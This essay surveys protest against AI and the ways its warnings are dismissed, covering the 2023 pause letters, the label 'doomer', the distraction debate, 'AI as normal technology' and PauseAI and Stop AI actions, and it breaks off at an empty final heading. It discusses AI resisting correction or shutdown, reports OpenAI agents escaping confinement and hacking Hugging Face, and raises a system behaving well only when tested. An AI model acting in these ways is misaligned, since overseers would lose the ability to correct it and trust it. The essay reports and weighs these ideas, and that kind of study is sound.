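# Protest against AI and the dismissal of its warnings as exaggeration

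## Who protests against AI, and what it means to call a warning exaggerated

People protest against artificial intelligence (AI) through street demonstrations, open letters, strikes, lawsuits and planning objections. They target the companies that build AI systems and the governments that permit or buy them. These protests have grown in several countries since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some protesters think AI could wipe out humanity, while others have lost work to it or live next to the data centers that run it. Whatever their grievance, they tend to be told that they are exaggerating. This is sometimes true, but judging when requires knowing what the protesters claim and what would count as exaggeration.

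### The strands of protest

The most far-reaching warnings concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two routes to it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People might use AI to do something terrible, such as designing a pathogen, or cause a disaster with it by accident. Or they might lose control of the AI, a worry that gets more attention in the literature. This second worry starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what one wants. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a system pursuing a slightly wrong one would tend to resist correction. If it had also become far more capable than people, perhaps by improving its own design, they could not regain control. The street groups PauseAI and Stop AI organise around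 this fear.

Workers and artists object to changes already under way. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that US employers cut more than 100,000 jobs in 2026 and gave AI as the reason, though that doesn't establish that AI was the cause. It also cites a 2026 study of visual artists in which 99% disliked AI and 85% refused to use it. Percentages this high may partly reflect who chose to respond.

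Other critics care about what AI systems do to people now, through biased decisions, invented facts or surveillance. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) collects 43 disputes over AI, many of them of this kind. In the Netherlands, an algorithm used on childcare benefits treated foreign or dual nationality as a sign of risk. In Britain in 2020, students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, the school-leaving results that university places depend on.

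Residents near data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, object to the electricity, water and land the centres use. Luccioni and LaCroix call this one of the most bipartisan issues in the US midterm elections of November 2026.

Protests against AI often mix different complaints. Luccioni and LaCroix describe posters that show Terminator-style robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots consume. Vandals left "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. A reply that is fair to one of these complaints may not address another at all.

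Two earlier campaigns opposed military uses of AI. In 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on weapons that select and kill targets on their own. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) recounts that states agreed to take up the subject that year, and that some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed an open letter about it. States were still discussing it in 2026. Google's staff got a result much faster. The company's work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense program to analyse drone footage automatically, became public in March 2018. About 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes such successes partly to the scarcity of AI specialists, which gave them bargaining power. But Pi and colleagues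 conclude that staff protests against Project Nimbus, Google's later contract with the Israeli government, were ineffective because the contract does not let the company withdraw.

### Five ways to dismiss a warning

Replies to such warnings fall roughly into five kinds. This provisional grouping is meant for comparing controversies and does not come from any of the writers discussed below.

1. The danger is unreal or remote.
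2. The people warning of it are hysterical or backward.
3. They have a hidden motive.
4. They distract from real harms.
5. Acting on the warning would cost more than it saves.

One way to test these charges is to ask whether the danger would be smaller, or the case for the remedy weaker, if they were true. Charges of hysteria, hidden motive and distraction fail this test, since even a hysterical person can be right about a danger. Only the claim that the danger is unreal addresses the danger, and only the claim about cost addresses the remedy.

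Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argues that the danger from AI is unreal, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into premises. He holds that a claim without testable predictions is religious speculation, and that the claim that AI will destroy humanity has none. He also thinks the claim contradicts itself, because it requires a machine capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a rule it follows blindly can send it off course.

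This is a proper argument, but the contradiction is weaker than it looks. The worry that Swoboda and colleagues describe is about a capable machine with the wrong goal, and being good at reaching a goal does not make the goal a good one. The point about testing is stronger against the final catastrophe than against the steps that supposedly lead to it. People can observe, for instance, whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them. In July 2026 agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. But people can interpret such an incident in different ways. Luccioni and LaCroix saw it as a corporate security failure, which talk of "rogue" software helped to excuse.

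Institutions also deny harms that have already happened. When a user complained about a chatbot run by NEDA, an American eating-disorder organisation, a vice-president accused the user of making it up. Pi and colleagues note that NEDA acknowledged the problem only after public scrutiny and confirming evidence.

People who dismiss a warning as hysteria may use everyday words like "Luddite" or the sociological term "moral panic", which means public alarm out of proportion to the danger. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, developed the idea from the outcry over the Mods and Rockers, British youth groups of the 1960s whose seaside disturbances were heavily covered in newspapers. In his account, the media present some person or event as a stylised threat to society's values, editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, and experts give their opinions on it. The panic then fades,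 sometimes after leading to new laws. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, lists the five features that a standard text uses to identify one: concern, hostility towards a culprit, consensus, disproportion and volatility. He also observes that, outside sociology, calling something a moral panic is now a stock way to play it down.

For Cohen, calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated it, either in itself, compared with more reliable sources, or compared with other, more serious problems. It does not settle whether the danger exists. He also gives an example of deflation. In 1999 a judicial inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager in London, found institutional racism in the police. Right-wing newspapers replied that the notion was meaningless and exaggerated, that some of the conclusions "bordered on the insane", and that a race-relations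 lobby had duped the judge. Within a few days they had alleged unreality, hysteria and hidden motives, on a subject unrelated to technology. Cohen thought their methods fit for a manual on how to prevent a moral panic.

Luccioni and LaCroix apply Cohen's concept of moral panic to AI. In the classic pattern, authorities denounce a weak group. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that in the case of AI, the heads and investors of the companies that make the product are the main people warning of catastrophe, and the culprit is a fictional, all-capable "AI" that matches no actual technology. The concept is hard to apply here because a fear counts as a panic only if it is out of proportion to the danger. Garland's example is the British alarm over gun crime in 2007, which could be compared with police figures showing that gun crime was falling. No such figures exist for a future catastrophe, so anyone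 who calls the fear of it a panic is assuming, without having shown it, that the danger is small.

The same paper sets out the hidden-motive charge in full. According to this charge, executives who say their product could destroy civilisation are advertising its power. Strict licensing may also hurt small competitors more than the large firms that can afford to comply. That would be a case of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and others who do not share the executives' interests have signed the same warnings. For a reader who cannot check the evidence and has to take somebody's word, an executive's motive is a reason to look for a more independent witness, but it does not indicate whether that witness will agree with the executive.

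Distraction is easier to mistake for an argument against the warning, because it at least mentions harm. Swoboda and colleagues set it out formally. Talk of existential risk, on this argument, increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame public discussion around the future, and turns legislators the same way. Anything with these effects distracts from the harms of today, so talk of existential risk does. On investment they find no evidence of causation. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply, and extra money could pay for work on both present and future harms. (One of the authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

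There is also a little evidence about attention. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classifies the AI risks in news coverage, and existential risks make up about 3.5% of the entries, compared with 6.1% for risks arising from AI policy and regulation. These figures cover only the news, and existential risks could still take up much of a minister's time. But Luccioni and LaCroix, who make the distraction charge, themselves report that jurisdictions from San Francisco to Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction amid public opposition. This suggests that concern about superintelligence has not stopped the public from noticing the strain on the electricity grid. Even if the charge is true and the two problems compete for limited attention, the future one is no smaller.

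In one case described by Pi and colleagues, authorities in São Paulo defended facial recognition in the metro on the mundane ground that abandoning the system would cost more than keeping it. The economist Albert Hirschman identified three arguments that opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution, in his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which grew into his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). The perversity argument is that a reform will produce the opposite of what it intends, the futility argument is that it will change nothing that matters, and the jeopardy argument is that it will endanger some earlier and valued achievement. Against a pause in AI development, the perversity argument is that careful developers would hand the lead to careless ones, the futility argument is that somebody will build it anyway, and the jeopardy argument is that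 the rules would put economic growth or open research at risk.

Hirschman had conservatives in mind, but he added in a note that others use these arguments too, and *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) also finds them on both the left and the right. Luccioni and LaCroix, who do not side with the industry, use two of them. They make the perversity argument when they say that protest against AI feeds the hype it opposes, and the futility argument when they say that policy for "AI" must fail because the word does not refer to a single class of technologies.

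An objection can follow a familiar pattern and still be right. In an essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman told reformers to take such objections seriously, since opponents are good at spotting the real dangers in a proposal. He also told them to stop claiming that disaster will follow unless their reform passes, which he called a form of blackmail. That advice works for someone who wants to redistribute income and can argue from fairness, but it does not help someone whose whole message is that a disaster is coming and whose case therefore depends entirely on the evidence.

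### When a warning is exaggerated

A warning is exaggerated when it claims more than the evidence available at the time supported. This test applies to the claim people actually made, including any "might" or percentage, and excludes evidence that emerged later.

The outcome is a poor guide to whether a warning was exaggerated. Suppose a scientist says that a technology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe within ten years, a sceptic says 1%, and ten years pass without a catastrophe. The scientist gave that result a probability of 0.90 and the sceptic gave it 0.99. Someone who found the two estimates equally believable at the start should now put the probability that the scientist's was right at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%, only slightly down from 50%. If the scientist had said 90%, that probability would have fallen to about 9%.

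A long record of warnings is better evidence of exaggeration than a single warning. If a forecaster warns of fifty independent dangers, each with a 10% risk, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has made fifty such warnings, none of which came true, has very probably been exaggerating. Warnings of extinction can never build up a record like that, because nobody would be left to record the first one that came true.

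Andreessen has a point here, since waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens won't show which alarmists were careless. But we can check the 10% against the evidence available when someone stated it. If that evidence supported only 0.1%, the warning was exaggerated, even if the catastrophe later happened.

It is harder to judge whether a warning was exaggerated when people act on it. In the late twentieth century, many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might treat "00" as 1900 instead of 2000. Engineers warned that payrolls, banks and power supplies could fail as the year 2000 began. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by the usual estimates, on finding and correcting the dates. When the night came, there were only scattered and mostly minor faults, and many people concluded that the warning had been a hoax.

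Little went wrong on the night the year 2000 arrived, as would have happened whether the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair. Sceptics point out that countries which did much less also came through. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries relied less on old software, or got corrected versions from suppliers abroad. A warning is a false alarm if it led to precautions against a danger later shown to be absent or negligible, and a quiet night after heavy precautions does not show this. The year-2000 problem produced both a sound warning and an exaggerated one. The fault itself was real, since engineers could set a clock forward and watch a program fail. But the predictions of social collapse, which led some households to stockpile food, went well beyond anything such tests had shown.

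Waiting for better evidence can make a technology harder to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course easily, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, jobs, habits and investments depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. People who warn early will therefore usually have thin evidence, and they are easiest to accuse of exaggeration when acting on their advice would be least difficult. This does not mean that people should act on every early warning, since on thin evidence they can also steer a technology away from a danger it never posed and lose the benefits.

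The disputes that Pi and colleagues studied suggest that institutions tend to wait before they act, though the cases were picked for variety and can't show how common each outcome is. Four ended in the year they began. In each, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the institution had an easy alternative. The dispute over Britain's A-level algorithm was one of the four, even though the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had called the algorithm "robust" and "dependable". The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development drew signatures and publicity but did not bring about a pause. The harm it warned of lay mostly in the future, and its demand went against the commercial direction of an entire industry.

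## The open letters of 2023 and the word "doomer"

### What the letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered every key developer, imposed by governments if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write safety rules strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

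The signatories asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs or eventually replace people, and whether anyone should risk losing control of civilisation. Because the letter combined these concerns, someone who cared only about propaganda could sign it in good conscience.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names when the letter came out, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed too, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Pranksters added some false names early on, including those of Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter.

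No major laboratory paused. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance and said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Outsiders could not check this, but if it was true, the leading developer was not yet doing what the signatories most wanted to stop. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July, less than four months after signing (Fortune, 2023). Aguirre (2024), who had organised the letter, wrote in *The Pause Letter* on its first anniversary that the companies had, "if anything", sped up.

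After the six months had passed, Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said people had kept quiet for fear of being branded "Luddite scaremongers", and he wanted to make it safe for them to speak. This aim is much easier to meet than the letter's demand for a pause, and he described it after that demand had failed. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making deep fears about AI normal to express, and lists what followed, including safety commitments by US companies and a British summit on advanced AI. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter was "virtue signaling" and had lost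 its organisers the trust of the developers they needed to persuade.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence. The signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They do not mention a pause or any other policy, which helps to explain who was willing to sign. Bill Gates had declined to sign the March letter because he didn't think asking one group to pause would solve the problem, but he signed this one. So did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed in March. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person, and nobody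 from Meta's leadership signed.

Such a short sentence is hard to call an exaggeration, because it gives no probability or date and claims only that the risk is big enough to deserve serious effort. A critic would have to show that the evidence in 2023 pointed to a risk too small to deserve that effort. Tegmark was more specific, telling Albergotti that the latest forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at all kinds of tasks, was 2026, and that superintelligence was predicted to follow within a year.

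### Evolution, jet engines and bootleggers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the best-known reply, the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), a week after the May statement. He describes AI as software that people own and control, and rejects the idea that it could come alive and decide to kill anyone. He argues that animals want to survive because evolution weeded out the ones that did not. Computer programs did not evolve that way, so he considers it a category error to expect one to want to harm humanity.

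That rebuts the fear as films portray it, but the usual argument for existential risk assumes only that an AI has a goal it couldn't achieve if it were switched off, not that it has a survival instinct.

Andreessen calls the widespread fear of AI a moral panic, which he describes as a social contagion, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He divides those who spread it into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", a pairing the economist Bruce Yandle coined for coalitions like the one behind America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, while bootleggers grew rich by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the Bootleggers are company heads who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to use. He expects the Bootleggers to win, as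 he thinks the big banks did after 2008, when reforms aimed at them left them bigger.

This argument is better than a bare accusation of bad motives because it includes a prediction about who will end up writing the rules. It counts against a licensing scheme that only the largest companies can afford, but much less against a rule that exempts small developers. Andreessen's firm invests in the start-ups that such licensing would burden, so his point about self-interest applies to him as well.

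LeCun and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued that the danger was remote. Ng had said in 2015 that worrying about evil superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, later compared calls to regulate superintelligence to someone demanding urgent rules for jet airliners in 1925, when nobody knew what a jet airliner would look like. Once engineers had jet engines to work on, they made them reliable through years of correction, and LeCun expects them to make AI reliable too, by building its goals and limits into the design.

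Jet engines became safe partly because investigators could study the ones that failed. People who fear losing control of AI think the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct the design. LeCun answers that machines will not go from harmless to uncontrollable overnight, so engineers will have plenty of small failures to learn from. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how gradual the change will be. Neither the history of aviation nor anyone's scientific awards can settle that question.

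In October 2023 Ng and LeCun also alleged regulatory capture. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. The allegation had some basis. Altman had asked the US Senate in May for an agency to license the most capable models, and TIME reported in June that OpenAI had meanwhile lobbied to soften the European Union's AI law. Together these suggest that OpenAI wanted regulation as long as it wasn't too burdensome. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, since it was giving its models away and stood to lose from limits on doing so.

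The allegation also fits the two letters unequally. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the May statement was a marketing ploy, and the heads of three leading laboratories had indeed signed it, at no cost to themselves. They had not signed the March letter, which would have stopped them from training their next models. If talk of catastrophe were mainly a business strategy, the demand that hurt the leading firms would be an odd part of it. (Musk, who had no competing model yet, is the obvious exception.)

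### How "doomer" spread

The word "doomer" predates the dispute over AI. In the 2000s it referred to people on internet forums who expected oil to run short and industrial society to collapse. In 2018 it became the name of a cartoon character, a gloomy young man with a cigarette, and some climate campaigners used it for people who had given up on stopping global warming. In discussions of AI it came to be used alongside "p(doom)", forum slang for the probability a person gives to a catastrophe caused by AI.

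Andreessen's essay brought the word to a wider audience. He wrote that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers are all paid to be doomers. Many AI ethicists think talk of extinction is nonsense, so he was using the word for anyone who makes a living by criticising AI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within five days. The board said he had not been candid with it, but The Economist, like many others, presented the episode as part of a split between "doomers" and "boomers".

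The label "doomer" was a poor fit even for the signatories of the pause letter. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed a sample of early signatories for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. WIRED covered their work that August under a headline saying that many who signed "weren't actually AI doomers". The paper had not been peer reviewed, and the signatories who agreed to an interview may not be typical. But its findings are consistent with the letter, which gives propaganda and jobs as much room as loss of control.

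By 2025 the word was in use at the White House. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. Some pessimists, he argued, had predicted that one AI system would start improving itself and leave all the others behind, but the leading companies' models remained close together. This is fair evidence against a single runaway leader, but it doesn't show whether someone could use any of those models to make a weapon. Critics also began to speak of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", implying that pessimism had become a business.

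"Doomer" lumps together people who agree on very little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists the word as an example of tribal name-calling and cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. A researcher who puts it at 5% and wants stricter testing gets the same name. The word also suggests resignation, which doesn't fit people who organise petitions for a pause, since they presumably think a pause could help.

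### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The first work in the pause letter's footnotes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the risks of large language models, including the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. Within days of the letter's release, the four replied that the signatories had cited them in support of a view they reject. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and wrote that harm from AI comes from the acts of people and companies. Their examples were the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

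This complaint is partly about attention and partly about blame. If people come to think of a chatbot as a mind that might get out of control, they may forget to ask which company released it and why. The point about blame would hold even if the public had unlimited attention.

Nature, a leading scientific journal, made the distraction charge in June 2023 in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It made much the same argument that Swoboda and colleagues later set out, and added that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one and weakens the case for regulation. It also objected that the discussion leaves out the people AI already harms.

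Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected the grievances on both sides. Critics of the safety camp call its fears "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have. The safety camp replies that its critics offer insults instead of arguments, and that fixing biased algorithms while ignoring the larger danger is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues also find that the two camps support many of the same policies. The pause letter supports this finding, since it asked for independent audits, labels on synthetic media and legal liability for harm caused by AI, all of which would help people whom AI is harming now.

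In a 2025 PNAS paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction draw concern away from present harms. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others headlines about its present effects on society, and others headlines about its benefits. Then they asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

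The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about these harms than about extinction. The study was large enough that a large distraction effect from reading headlines would very probably have shown up. If the three experiments were equal in size and each had three or four groups, a group held about a thousand people. Comparing two groups that large gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one eighth of a standard deviation, which is small by the standards of opinion research.

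Hoes and Gilardi's results rule out one version of the distraction charge, in which members of the public hear about extinction and stop caring about bias. But their experiments measured what people said they worried about soon after reading a few headlines, which is quite unlike living through three years of coverage. Participants could also say they worried about both risks, whereas a minister with one afternoon for AI or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Nature's editors were talking mostly about decision-makers like these, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

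In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) made a rough count of research by using language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, while papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Because the conferences were growing, the number of ethics papers still rose from 318 a year to 1,213, although their share at the mainstream technical conferences fell to 4.2%. Ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety, but that can't be determined from a count. Silva believes that safety has overshadowed ethics. Silva also found, awkwardly for both sides, that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with the catastrophic dangers that are supposed to be the field's reason for existing, such as AI systems that deceive their developers or help to make biological weapons. Most were about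 how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave.

The evidence on lawmaking is thinner. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that enthusiasm for safety changed the European Union's AI law. In the draft of April 2021, "safety" usually meant the safety of people and appeared beside health and fundamental rights. In December 2023 the European Parliament announced a deal to ensure that "AI in Europe is safe". But this comparison is between a legal text and a press release, and the same sentence of the press release also promises respect for fundamental rights. The final law still puts special duties on AI used in hiring and credit scoring, which can cause the present harms that the safety camp supposedly pushed aside.

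### The case that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most careful recent argument that the fears are overstated, and it contains no accusations of hysteria. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world at the pace that people and institutions change, and that people can stay in charge of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean trivial.

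Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Adoption can be slow even when laboratories move fast. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, with the slowest adoption in places like hospitals, where mistakes can kill people.

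Next they shift the question from intelligence to power. They argue that a system can do damage only through what people connect it to, and that engineers can limit the damage in many ways, such as restricting the system's permissions, monitoring what it does, installing automatic cut-offs and using other software to check its work. Much future human work, they suggest, will consist of this kind of supervision. They also use this argument to answer the worry that a machine might pursue a badly stated goal to a disastrous end. A system that misunderstood its instructions so badly would fail at minor tasks first, so nobody would put it in charge of a power grid.

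Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prepare to absorb shocks, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, and should not try to confine advanced AI to a few trusted companies. Confinement would be hard to enforce, and if it worked, everyone would depend on those companies. They also think that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so such estimates should not drive policy.

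Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster change, replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had taken up chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. Their more serious objection was that a company using AI to build better AI does not need hospitals or factories to adopt anything, so the slow spread of AI through the rest of the economy would not hold back that process if it accelerated.

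The argument about promotion also has a gap. It works for an incompetent system, because people can see its mistakes, but a system capable enough to recognise a test could behave well in minor jobs and differently in important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and think developers can learn to detect it. Perhaps they can, but OpenAI's agents were supposed to be confined when they broke out and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company regained control, and the escape doesn't show that better controls are impossible, but it does count against the ones a leading company had in place.

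In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with members of the AI Futures Project for the magazine Asterisk. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a "strong" AGI, and that a strong AGI built in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. So anyone who cites "normal technology" as proof that there is nothing to fear is claiming more than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They think a strong AGI is unlikely to come soon, and most of their disagreement with the pessimists depends on that forecast.

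### Why experts disagree

One explanation for such disagreements is that the sceptics have not read the relevant work. To test this, Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly researchers with papers at a leading conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

The respondents were less neatly divided than the public debate. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% also thought such risks "generally overstated". A person can take a danger seriously and still think that others exaggerate it.

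Field then asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on. Only 21% knew it fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, which concerns how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature.

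The link with instrumental convergence is weak. The correlation was -0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (the correlation squared). Much of that may be due to the safety researchers, who numbered ten at most. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. Most of them came from the same fellowship programme that funded the survey. Ten worried people who know the term can produce a modest correlation in a sample of 111, even if familiarity makes no difference among everybody else.

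Even if the link is real, the fear may have come first, because people who already fear AI have a reason to read about its dangers. Field also had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other technologies, and their opinions barely changed. One short text is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics only need to be informed.

Even if reading the literature made people worry, the worry could still be mistaken. People who have studied astrology know its terms better than astronomers do, and are more inclined to believe in it. A sceptic could also point out that the most concerned participants in the survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others. If ignorance of safety research discredits the sceptics, this gap discredits the worried by the same reasoning.

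## Street protests against AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job as chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. The group held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Politico counted five protesters and called them a "rag-tag group".

PauseAI kept the letter's demand for a pause but dropped the six-month limit. It wants a treaty banning the training of more powerful general AI systems until someone can show that they are safe. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would decide when this condition had been met. PauseAI thinks governments could enforce such a treaty because only a few companies can make the chips that large models need. Meindertsma cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987,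 under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as an example of a treaty that worked.

The early protests were tiny. On 13 May 2024, shortly before an AI safety summit in Seoul, about 20 people stood outside the British government's technology department, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). PauseAI said protests took place that day in 14 cities across 12 countries, while Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, counted 13 countries. PauseAI's leaders were ruling out even sit-ins for the time being. One leader said they were not "the type of person to lead a movement that isn't completely legal".

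### Stop AI in the street and in court

Activists willing to break the law formed Stop AI in Oakland, California, in 2024. They want a permanent worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. On 22 February 2025, several of them chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting on the pavement a few feet away. According to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), they refused to move, so the officers cited them and someone cut the chain.

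Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She argued necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, testified for her as an expert. The jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts, but the judge dismissed the count of interfering with a business on First Amendment free-speech grounds. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, which credits cut to seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She went to jail on 14 August 2026.

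The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end". David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, said Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta To*. Neither was neutral, and the verdict is little evidence of whether the jurors believed in the danger. In California, a defendant who pleads necessity must show, among other things, that she faced an emergency and had no adequate legal alternative, so a juror could have believed everything Russell said and still thought Kaufmyn should have moved to the pavement.

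The trials gave Stop AI some publicity. In November 2025 someone from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which was representing members of the group, served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn told an audience of about 20 people that Stop AI was turning its attention from company executives to City Hall, because politicians are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

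### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, another founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in September 2025. He took only water, electrolytes and vitamins. On the first day, he delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei, the company's head, to stop developing more advanced AI. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind and Anthropic* reports that he was still waiting for a reply after more than a week.

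Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France, then began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He asked for less than Reichstadter, who wanted Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors did. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing new frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their time, if the other leading companies agreed to a pause. He hoped that once enough company heads had said this, they could coordinate a pause. Stop the AI Race, the group he went on to lead, adopted the same demand.

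### London, February 2026

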